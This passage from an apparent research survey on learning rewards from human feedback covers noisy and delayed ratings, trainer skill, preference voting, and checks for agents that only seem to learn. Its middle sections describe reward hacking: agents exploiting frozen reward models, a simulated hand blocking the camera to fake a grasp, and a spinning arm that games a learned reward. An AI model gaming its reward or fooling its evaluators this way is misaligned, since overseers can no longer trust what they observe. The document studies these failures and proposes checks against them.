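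The RIME method ignores answers to which the reward model gives a very low probability, and reverses the least likely ones. This filter is lenient early on, when the reward model is still poor, and becomes stricter later. RIME also trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration bonus, so that the agent's goal doesn't change abruptly when the comparisons begin. It did significantly better than earlier methods when answers were wrong.

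A filter like this can only catch errors that conflict with most of the other answers. If a trainer consistently misjudges the same kind of clip, the reward model learns her mistake, and the filter may then discard or reverse her occasional correct answers. Tests with simulated trainers that flip answers at random can't reveal this problem.

Methods vary in how much error they can tolerate. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), a simulated trainer marks stretches of behaviour as relevant or irrelevant to the desired skills. Results got significantly worse once more than half of the feedback was wrong, which is also when random flips begin to rank irrelevant behaviour above relevant behaviour. Christiano and colleagues guarded against errors by treating every answer as slightly uncertain, but this brought only marginal gains when Lee and colleagues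 tested it with 10% wrong answers.

### Late, missing and interrupted feedback

Real-time signals can also be correct but arrive late. *DQN-TAMER* examines this in two small grids. In Maze, the agent starts five squares from the goal. In Taxi, it must pick up a passenger and then drive to a destination. A simulated trainer gives +1 when a move shortens the distance to the current target and −1 when it doesn't. The signal arrives immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%.

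An agent that added the trainer's signals to the environment reward learned Maze faster than one without a trainer when the signals arrived immediately, but this advantage disappeared with the delay.

Late feedback can teach an agent the wrong behavior because its actions follow patterns. For example, if an agent often steps away from the goal and then steps back, a late "bad" meant for the first step lands on the second. The agent then learns not to step back toward the goal, and more feedback with the same delay reinforces the error. If late signals landed on random actions, they would only dilute the correct ones.

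The combined agent, DQN-TAMER, coped best. It credits each signal equally to the three latest steps, which doesn't match the true delays but includes the right step. It uses the predicted signals only to choose actions, as in Knox and Stone's action biasing. Their weight halves about every 6,900 steps, so any errors in the predictions gradually lose influence.

Less frequent feedback slowed learning for every method that used it, Deep TAMER most of all. In another test, the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER kept improving because it also learned from the environment reward.

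The researchers also trained a small robot car in a real maze by reading a person's face. A program counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned to get through the maze, which isn't surprising, because by the arithmetic above, random errors at that rate roughly double the feedback needed. But the demonstration had no comparison group. The errors are also probably not random. For example, if the program mistakes one person's look of concentration for anger, it will give the car negative feedback throughout the session.

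### The same behaviour, a different rating

Trainers may also change what they reward as the agent improves, as the COACH researchers argued. Ji and Chen looked for this in recordings from the GUIDE study, using an image-recognition network to find short clips that looked alike but were at least 100 steps apart in the same session. In the pairs they show, all from one trainer, nearly identical behaviour got very different ratings. Maps of the clips from all 50 trainers showed no clear link between how a clip looked and how the trainer rated it, at least in the two maze tasks.

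Ji and Chen attribute the variation in ratings to trainers praising exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the target. That is plausible, but their evidence shows only that ratings varied, not that they moved in a particular direction, and lapses of attention would produce the same result. Each clip also covers just three images, so it omits things the trainer may have been reacting to, such as the agent having spent the last ten seconds in the same corner.

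Pref-GUIDE, the proposed remedy, suits slow drift. Suppose a trainer begins leniently, giving 0.5 for searching the maze and 0.1 for standing still. Eight minutes later she expects more and gives −0.1 and −0.5 for the same behaviours. A model fitted to the raw numbers can learn that standing still is sometimes better, because the early 0.1 for standing still is higher than the later −0.1 for searching. Comparisons within each period rank searching higher both times, because her change of standard lowers both ratings equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

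Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within windows of about five seconds. Each window holds ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Ji and Chen then fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in ordinary preference learning. Removing either the windows or the ties made the agents perform noticeably worse.

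In Pref-GUIDE, the agent first learns as in GUIDE for ten minutes (five in Bowling). The trainer then leaves, and the new reward model guides the agent for another 50 minutes (15 in Bowling). With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure. Comparing nearby ratings removes the effect of slow changes in a trainer's standard, but it doesn't correct ratings that are unreliable from one second to the next.

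### Who makes a good trainer?

The cognitive tests come from the original GUIDE study. Before the training sessions, Zhang and colleagues gave each trainer six short tests:

- lining up a ball with a target by eye
- clicking as soon as the screen changes colour
- predicting where a moving ball will be a second later
- recognising a shape after rotation
- finding the piece that fits another piece
- identifying a maze from a video of someone moving through it

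People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of the relationship is unclear because the article gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and a correlation can't be larger than 1. The two shape puzzles (rotation and fitting) were the best predictors of overall success.

Zhang and colleagues chose their top 15 by these scores, not by how well the agents performed, so their comparison is fairer than the one between the best and worst five trainers in Mountain Car, where luck widened the gap. The individual tests are weaker evidence because six tests and three tasks give 18 possible correlations, and about one would look significant by chance. The scores may also partly measure effort, since someone who concentrates on a dull reaction test probably also concentrates when training an agent.

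Trainers with faster reflexes did better in Hide-and-Seek, the task with the moving opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick feedback is more likely to match the action it refers to. GUIDE shifts everyone's ratings back by one second in this task, so if a trainer takes two seconds to respond, her ratings are applied one second too late, even though her judgment may be as good as anyone's. Measuring each person's delay before training might remove part of the difference between trainers, though nobody tested this in the GUIDE data.

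### Letting fifty people vote

In their other method, Ji and Chen fit a separate reward model to each trainer's ratings, and all 50 models vote on which clip in a pair is better. The vote split becomes the label, so a narrow majority gives a label close to a tie. They then fit a final reward model to these labels.

Voting gave the best results on every task, whether it used the top 15 trainers or all 50. On the two maze tasks, it beat the hand-written reward that Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit for GUIDE. Independent errors cancel well in a large group. For example, if 50 models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

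But voting draws on feedback from fifty people, which comes to more than eight hours for each maze task, while GUIDE and the individual version of Pref-GUIDE use ten minutes. Its lead over them therefore doesn't show that it uses feedback more efficiently. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model fitted to everyone's data, which Ji and Chen also tried. That model did better than voting in Bowling but not in the mazes, so on the harder tasks voting does seem to have some advantage beyond the extra data.

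Ji and Chen's vote counts don't clearly support their belief that voting filters out the noise from weaker trainers. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group and cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes, depending on the task, while the top 15 cast about 31% at most. If the low scorers' models had been much noisier, they should have been on the losing side more often. Given enough clips, most of the models may have learned roughly the same ordering, and averaging may have helped by smoothing out small errors in all of them.

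### When people want different things

Voting makes sense if there is one right answer and people make different mistakes. All 50 trainers wanted the same thing, which was for the agent to find the treasure. But if 60 out of 100 people want a robot to walk fast and 40 want it to walk calmly, a single reward model can't distinguish them from 100 people who all want speed but press the wrong key 40% of the time. More data increases the model's confidence that everyone wants speed.

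Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this but leaves each model with little data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups and learns one reward model per group. Each person labels a few clips as good or bad. PREC assigns each person to the model that best predicts their labels, refits each model mainly to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

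A few labels can be enough to match someone to a group. Suppose a person labels ten clips, and one group's model gives each of her labels a probability of 70%, while another's gives 50%. The odds in favour of the first group are (0.7 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 29 to 1, even though its model is far from certain about any one clip. When a group has very few members, its model could easily fit their errors, so PREC also gives everyone else's labels a small weight.

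In simulated walking and running tasks, PREC served its users better overall than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each person, but Kim and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. Real people may not fall into a few distinct groups, and the designer must choose the number of groups in advance.

### How real ratings differ from simulated ones

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people rate clips of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and the one-legged Hopper. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. In effect it fits the average rating a clip would get, so it tolerates errors that leave the averages in the right order. For example, if a clip that deserves a 3 gets a 2,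 a 3 and a 4 equally often, its average is still 3.

In a simulated test, R4 did about as well when 80% of the ratings were off by one class as an earlier rating method did when 10% were. These errors were mild, though, because they were small and as likely to be too high as too low.

The eight human participants behaved quite differently from the simulated trainer:

| | Simulated trainer | Participants |
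|---|---|---|
| Rating classes | Set by the researchers | Chosen by each person, from 4 to 12 |
| Clips per class | Equal | Very uneven, sometimes only one |
| Clips with similar environment reward | Similar ratings | Often different ratings |

R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. It also beat the earlier method, with average returns of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper and −28 against −45 on the arm. Each of these agents learned from 100 ratings by one person.

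Kharyal and colleagues see the different ratings for similar rewards as a sign that people care about things the environment reward leaves out, but some of the differences may be errors. The study has no way to separate the two, because its only measure is the environment reward. The participants were also easier to learn from than most trainers would be. Seven of the eight worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. The instructions described good behaviour, for example that an arm that stays near the target is better than one that reaches it and leaves, and participants could skip any clip they were unsure about.

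### What a simulated trainer can establish

If an agent learns from a simulated trainer, its algorithm can recover a known reward from answers based on that reward. A method that fails this test is unlikely to succeed with people who judge by the same standard less reliably. Simulation is also the best way to isolate a cause, because experimenters could not get human trainers to make exactly 10% random errors, and no others, across ten runs of four tasks.

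Success with simulated trainers doesn't show that real people make the same errors. Lee and colleagues gave each simulated trainer a single fault and acknowledge that none may match a real person. A tired person might be late, short-sighted and careless at once, and most careless about the clips that are hardest to judge. Simulations can also use an unrealistic amount of feedback. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for the robot-arm tasks, which would take one person about 27 hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

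Human trainers can do better than a perfect simulated trainer, which can only repeat the environment reward. They did so in Ant, Enduro and Pac-Man, where they rewarded useful behaviour that the score ignored or that the program marked down.

Average scores can hide differences between human and simulated feedback. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replacing simulated answers with human ones lowered the average score over seven sets of recordings only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the losses on the walking robot were much larger. Nothing in the simulated results suggested that those losses would occur.

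The design of a trial can also make human participants behave more like simulated trainers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons to teach a robot arm to open a window. The screen displayed each clip's total environment reward, so the volunteers could pick the higher number, as a simulated trainer does. The researchers also asked them to avoid ties. PEBBLE struggled, while a method that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often. With so few comparisons, PEBBLE's trouble may have come from too little feedback as much as from human error.

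Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them with people other than themselves.

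## When does an agent only seem to have learned the task?

An agent trained from feedback can do well for reasons that have little to do with the feedback. Suppose a trainer gives +1 at every step of CartPole, whatever the agent does, and the agent maximizes total future reward. The episode ends when the pole falls, so the agent collects more reward by keeping it up, and it learns to balance. Anyone who saw only the result would think the trainer had taught it well.

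If the trainer stopped paying attention while teaching Mountain Car and the agent kept receiving one point per step, it would learn to stay in the valley instead of reaching the flag. A car that reaches the flag on step 120 would earn 120 points, while one that stays in the valley until the time limit would earn 200.

### Endings that contain the answer

With the same reward at every step, the rule for ending an episode decides what the agent learns:

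| Reward at every step | CartPole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Balances the pole | Stays away from the flag |
| 0 | Has nothing to learn from | Has nothing to learn from |
| −1 | Drops the pole as soon as it can | Drives to the flag, once it has found it |

The built-in rewards of these two tasks are constant too, at +1 per step in CartPole and −1 in Mountain Car. They distinguish good behaviour from bad only through when the episode ends, which depends on a rule that a programmer wrote for the task. A myopic agent such as TAMER can't learn from this because it considers only the immediate reward, which is the same for every action.

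The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, warns that an algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. An algorithm that happens to be biased towards the right sign will therefore look skilled. The documentation cites an experiment in which GAIL, a method that learns a reward by distinguishing an expert's behaviour from the agent's, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

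*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tiny tasks designed to expose this kind of bias. The agent can move between two states for ten steps, or end the episode as early as its second move by entering a third state. Every step is worth +1 in the first task, so the agent should stay in the first two states, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. An algorithm that has learned only a constant positive reward gets a perfect score on the first task and fails the second.

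Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested one implementation on one task could therefore have concluded either that GAIL matches the expert or that it does worse than random.

One preference-learning program matched the expert in some runs and did no better than chance in others. It compared clips of equal length, which all have the same total reward in the tasks tested, so it learned nothing from the comparisons. The reward model kept its random starting values, which were sometimes right.

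Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by removing or hiding early episode endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for falling. The agent never saw that penalty directly, so it had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad.

A fixed horizon also makes it possible to teach something other than the built-in task. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, changed CartPole so that every episode lasted 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track or the cart left the screen. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random play and used preferences over clips from them to train three behaviours:

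| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the random recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

No constant reward could produce all three, so the preferences must have made the difference. Balancing for 111 steps would be a poor score in ordinary CartPole, but here it is much better evidence that the agent learned from preferences than a perfect score would be there.

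Having more than one way to end an episode also helps. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that in a grid world where only the goal ends the episode, any negative reward will drive the agent there, so that grid can't reveal reward bias. The pit near the start of Knox and Stone's grid provided a better test by giving the agent another way to end the episode.

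The imitation library blocks training of GAIL or a preference learner on tasks where episodes vary in length, unless the user overrides the check. Its documentation allows a few exceptions, such as a robot hand that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if the robot falls over. That ending reveals very little about the task, though researchers should still disclose the rule.

### Recordings that contain the answer

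An agent that trains offline, from a fixed set of recordings, can get the answer from the recordings themselves. Shin and colleagues took 17 popular sets, replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward of the set, and trained agents as usual. These are four of the results, measured by the true reward:

| Recordings | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the average reward | Trained on zero reward | Random policy |
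|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre agent | 1,152 | 1,193 | 963 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert agent | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random agent | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Maze, trips between random points | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

In the first two rows, an agent trained with zero reward did about as well as one trained with the exact reward. With zero reward, the algorithm Shin and colleagues used just copies the recorded actions, which works well if the recorded agent was good. In the maze, the recorded trips are aimless, so copying them doesn't bring the agent to the target, and the reward matters. Shin and colleagues judged only five of the 17 sets suitable for testing a learned reward.

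A learned reward can look impressive if it isn't compared with the average reward, which contains no information. On the Hopper recordings in the table, agents trained on rewards learned from simulated preferences scored between 89 and 94, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward gives 100. The average reward gives 104 on the same scale.

Pessimism in the training algorithm, as well as copying, can make an agent seem to have learned the task. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents could perform well even when every reward had the wrong sign. Offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about behaviour that the recordings don't cover, because the agent can't try it out. This keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is mostly sensible, the agent's will be too.

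Researchers can screen for this before they start. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks each set of recordings by training agents with zero, random and reversed rewards, because a set on which these agents do well is unsuitable for testing preference learning. This matters for several recent offline trials with people. If the score on Hopper barely changes when human answers replace simulated ones, the human answers may have been good, or answers from either source may have had little effect on the score.

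### A hand in front of the camera

In the cases so far, the agent performed well, and the mistake was to credit the feedback. An agent can also only appear to perform well. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the same system that Christiano and colleagues describe, reports on a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that on the trainer's screen it appeared to be holding the object.

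The trainer correctly judged what was on the screen. Her answers were consistent, a reward model could have predicted them perfectly, and more comparisons would only have reinforced the trick. The learning objective differed from the task objective because she was judging a picture of the object, while the task depended on the object itself.

OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This solved the problem in this case, but they had to discover the trick before they could counter it, and the lines probably wouldn't help with a different illusion, such as a hand that pins the object against a wall. A more general check is to measure something outside the trainer's view, such as whether the object rises when the hand does, or to show finished episodes to other people from a second camera.

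The post gives one example of this failure and doesn't say how often it happened, so it shows only that the failure is possible. It is unlikely in most of the small environments used in this field. In a grid world or Tetris, the screen shows the whole state, so nothing is hidden from the person judging the agent.

### Predicted reward up, true score down

A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that no trainer has judged, and an agent that maximises its predictions will tend to find those errors. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in 2018 by freezing the reward model from the best run of each Atari game and using it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

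In those three games, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed. A researcher who could see only the predicted reward would have concluded that the agent was learning very well. Ibarz and colleagues plot one run per game, so the curves illustrate the failure but are weaker evidence of how reliably it occurs.

The paper traces the exploits partly to timing. The predicted totals followed the true score fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. Suppose a model has learned that picking up a key is good, but its predictions rise when the character is standing next to the key. This hardly matters over a long stretch of normal play, because a character next to a key usually takes it, but an agent that maximises the predictions can stand there indefinitely without taking the key.

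Fresh feedback usually corrects such errors. Once the agent uses an exploit regularly, the trainer sees clips of it and rejects them, and the reward model then predicts less reward for it. In their ordinary runs, where feedback continued throughout, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong. They found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that continued human feedback prevents the problem in Atari games.

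That reading of their results is reasonable, but it has two limits. The trainer has to recognise the exploit as bad, which she couldn't do with the false grasp. Her own preferences can also cause the agent to get stuck. In games that need a lot of exploration, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, and the resulting reward models kept the agent repeating fruitless behaviour.

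Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder failure in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons before training instead of during it, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses nearly every point, so the reward model was trained on many examples of losing and very few of winning. A two-second clip from one of those rallies would look like competent play.

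Some recent work sends the exploits to the trainer on purpose. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a person first writes a rough reward, and an agent trains on it and finds its loopholes. The trainer then compares that agent's behaviour with the behaviour of a safe but unremarkable reference policy, and the program learns a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

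When the trainer prefers the reference behaviour but the written reward scores the other one higher, the program could raise the reward for the reference behaviour or lower it for the other. The method favours lowering, because most known loopholes come from rewards that are too high. On a set of tasks designed to encourage exploitation, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons were simulated, so nobody knows yet how well people would spot the loopholes.

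The simplest way to catch exploitation is to record both the reward the agent observes and its true performance, and some studies now do this routinely. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports both over ten runs of each task. In one of its grid worlds, the task is to move a box up, but triggering a faulty cell moves the box down and gives the agent 5 points each time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the true reward rises at first and then falls as training against a reward model continues.

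### A reward model that can't train a second agent

The frozen-model test took up half a page of the 2018 article and is the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first trained an agent and a reward model together, as usual, with a simulated trainer. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent that started with random behaviour, and used the true reward to measure how well the new agent learned.

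McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forwards. They always used 2,000 comparisons but varied the original agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

As the original agents trained longer, their performance improved, but the performance of new agents trained on their reward models declined. Researchers usually report only the original agent's results, and by that measure they would have picked the 8-million-step version as the best, even though new agents trained on its reward model performed worst.

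The comparisons suggest an explanation, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. An agent that practises a lot between rounds of feedback soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running, and the reward model learns to distinguish good running from very good running. With less practice, the clips cover everything from flailing to running. A new agent begins by flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of flailing can't guide its first improvements. But extra practice had no such effect in a 10-by-10 grid world.

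Another grid from McKinney and colleagues shows a different cause. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had little information about the outer room and sometimes predicted very high rewards there. These errors didn't change the original agents' behavior. But a new agent, which the researchers calculated directly as the near-optimal policy for the frozen reward model, went straight to the squares with very high predicted rewards. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

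Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this grid. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 20 for some square in the outer room, where it has no data, and the other four predict 0. The average is 4, less than the 10 points available in the best squares of the inner room, so the agent would no longer prefer the outer square. With five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one model or five, so ordinary testing would have shown no benefit from the extra models.

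McKinney and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants a working agent, because she can keep the agent and throw the reward model away. But then the feedback has trained a policy, and the claim that the system has learned what she wants is too strong. The difference matters in practice if she later wants to use a better algorithm, or train a robot with a different body, without giving all the feedback again. *FLoRA* (2025) deals with a related case, adapting an old reward model to a new preference. It changes only a small number of parameters, so that a few new comparisons don't overwrite what the model had learned.

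These experiments are small, and McKinney and colleagues say that the remedies may not work in larger tasks. But the failure does occur in larger tasks, as the Atari results show.

### Right about the clips, wrong about the task

A natural way to check a reward model is to see how often it predicts the trainer's choice on pairs it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how little this can prove. They gave reward models more than 52,000 simulated comparisons in each of three robot tasks, then trained agents on them:

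| Task | Choices predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the failure came from the reward model rather than the learning algorithm. The agent trained on the reward model learned to fold its arm and spin, which the model rewarded with an average return of 45. The agent that could reach the target received an average return of only 3 from the same model.

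The clips came from an expert that sometimes acted at random. In them, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, and the model learned this weak link. Suppose it adds 0.01 to the reward at each step for every unit of joint speed. Speeds in the clips range from 0 to 5, so this adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes which clip scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200 gets an extra 2 points per step, which can outweigh everything else. The test pairs came from the same kind of clips as the training pairs, so none of them showed a spinning arm.

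Removing the irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was relevant to the task. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Because the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

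The opposite problem, a missing measurement, was just as damaging. In one version of the feeding task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included every measurement. When the measurements of the food were removed, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without those measurements. They were therefore unnecessary for performing the task but necessary for the reward model, because the preferences depended on the food.

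Accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between models. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the behaviour in the clips, but it performed even worse because the penalty gave it something else to exploit. They see more promise in collecting new comparisons as the agent changes, which also worked in Atari. A trainer who saw the spinning arm even a few times would presumably have rejected it.

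Inspecting a reward model can sometimes reveal that it relies on the wrong cue. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a grid world where a goal square appears in one of two corners and the agent gets 1 point for covering it. They measured which pixels affected the model's prediction and began to suspect that it was checking whether a goal was visible anywhere. Covering the goal removes it from the image, so this check predicts the correct reward throughout normal play.

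To test their suspicion, they created images that the game would never produce. With no goal in the image, the model predicted a reward of about 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it predicted about 0. With many goals, it predicted a negative reward.

Yet agents trained on this model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. A wrong rule does no harm as long as it ranks behaviour in the right order. Michaud and colleagues write that this rule would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals when touched, because the agent would go straight to the object and never reach a goal.

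In the Atari game Seaquest, a reward model relied mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, the model relied on the ball instead. Both models learned from the true rewards, so errors in human feedback did not cause the Seaquest model to pick up the wrong cue. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the score to prevent this problem. If the score stays visible, an experiment may only test whether a network can detect a change in the digits.

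Agents can make the same kind of mistake without any error in the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, in which the player has to get a coin that always lies to the right. An agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. Moving it is therefore a good test, and is easy to do in a small environment.

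### Studies that flatter the method

Even when an agent has learned the task from feedback, the published result may exaggerate how well the method works, for example by showing only the best of several runs. Freire and colleagues ran their preference learner 15 times on each diagnostic task and found that, on many tasks, some runs matched the expert while others were little better than random. If a method works in half of its runs, the best of three runs will be a success 88% of the time.

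Choosing which runs to plot can also distort a comparison. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward, they used the most successful run for the simulated trainer but had only one run for human feedback. They disclose this, but the plots may still make human feedback look somewhat worse by comparison than it was.

Results from a small number of trainers can owe a lot to luck. Shin and colleagues recruited six people to teach an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, and all six succeeded. That is encouraging, but if the true success rate were only 61%, all six would still succeed about one time in twenty. With three trainers, a true success rate of only 37% would give a perfect result about as often.

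The algorithms' designers did the training themselves in the robot experiments with COACH, in Deep COACH, and in PEBBLE's human trials. A designer knows what kind of feedback the algorithm is designed to use, notices when feedback has the wrong effect, and has a reason to persist. Someone who has read only a page of instructions may have none of these advantages.

### Five checks

None of these checks requires a new algorithm, and in a small environment most of them take hours rather than weeks.

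- **Fix the horizon.** Let episodes continue after the agent has failed or finished. The imitation library's documentation recommends *seals*, a set of standard robot tasks already converted in this way.
- **Try a constant reward.** Train the same algorithm with +1, 0 and −1 at every step. If one of these agents comes close to the one trained on feedback, the task can't show what the feedback contributed.
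- **Keep a true score hidden from the agent, and plot it beside the predicted reward for the whole run.** Exploitation may begin late, so a final average or an early stop can miss it. Where no true score exists, people who took no part in the training can judge complete episodes, preferably from another camera angle.
- **Retrain from scratch.** Freeze the reward model and train several new agents on it. This is essential if anyone plans to reuse the model, and optional if the original agent is all that anyone needs.
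- **Bring in new trainers.** Recruit people who didn't design the method, decide beforehand how many sessions to run, and report every one of them, including those in which the trainer gave up.

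## When do demonstrations, corrections or automated feedback work better?

How much an agent can learn in a minute of training depends on what the trainer does. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a trainer can compare 12 or 13 pairs of clips a minute. Trainers who used Deep TAMER on Bowling gave about 67 good/bad signals a minute. If a trainer drives the Mountain Car herself, at one step every 0.15 seconds, the agent can record 400 states a minute and the action she took in each.

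These counts overstate the value of driving, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and she may drive badly. Still, for some tasks, judging is probably not the best use of her time.

### Judging or showing

In 2011 Knox, Taylor and Stone compared TAMER with learning from demonstration in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Sixteen undergraduates in an introductory computer science course taught agents CartPole and then Mountain Car. For each task, they taught one agent with reward and punishment keys and another by controlling the cart or car themselves. They practised both methods beforehand and used them in random order. Both agents looked up the recorded moments most similar to the current one. The TAMER agent used them to predict the student's feedback, and the other agent copied what the student had done.

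Demonstration did better than feedback on both tasks, but the two were almost level when the researchers compared only the sessions in which students used their second method. This is weak evidence, since only two students used feedback second in CartPole and four in Mountain Car, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

The researchers' explanation is that students already know how to play a video game but need practice to train an agent by key press. In the 2009 Mountain Car study, where trainers had more preparation and high scores to beat, the human-trained agents came much closer to the demonstrators' performance. Feedback also improved after the researchers started telling students to press the keys often, but demonstrations improved at the same time, so the later students may simply have been better teachers.

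Feedback has the advantage that the trainer watches the agent's own policy and can see its weaknesses, whereas a demonstrator sees only her own performance. In Mountain Car, agents that learned from demonstrations consistently drove worse than the students who had taught them, while the TAMER agents, which learned from feedback, did about as well in tests as during training. One reason is that a mistake can take an imitator to a state where it has no example to copy, which leads to further mistakes. An imitator that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 steps.

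When nobody can perform a task, people can teach it only by judging the agent's attempts. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with too many joints to control by hand. People can judge what they cannot do if the result shows how well the agent did. Nobody could have steered Hopper through a backflip joint by joint, but people could see whether it landed upright. Trainers still have to know what good behaviour looks like, because a good move can look like a mistake until much later. A trainer who doesn't know that the Mountain Car must back up first will punish it for moving away from the flag. The researchers therefore recommend that trainers learn to do a new task themselves, or watch someone do it well, before they judge an agent.

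### Judging or advising

A trainer can also name the next action while the agent stays in control. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* with 20 university students who had no machine learning experience. The students were all told how to solve Mountain Car before they started, and they had half a second at each step to press a key.

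Ten participants judged the car's last action, with a "yes" adding 1 to the environment reward and a "no" subtracting 1. The other ten recommended left or right, and the car took that action. Participants stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

| | Advisers compared with judges | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with input | More than twice as many | 0.04 |
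| Share of available steps with input | Almost twice as high | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | Almost twice as high | Below 0.000001 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the known best policy, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the judges were right little more than half the time at best, which is only slightly better than pressing keys at random.

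Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused the gap. Advice such as "left" is usually still correct one step late, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next, but a late "no" may be applied to a different action from the one the adviser meant, since an untrained agent keeps switching. The advisers' errors fit this account, as they clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The program credited every judgement to the latest action and did not allow for reaction time, as TAMER does, so much of the gap may come from the program rather than from judging itself.

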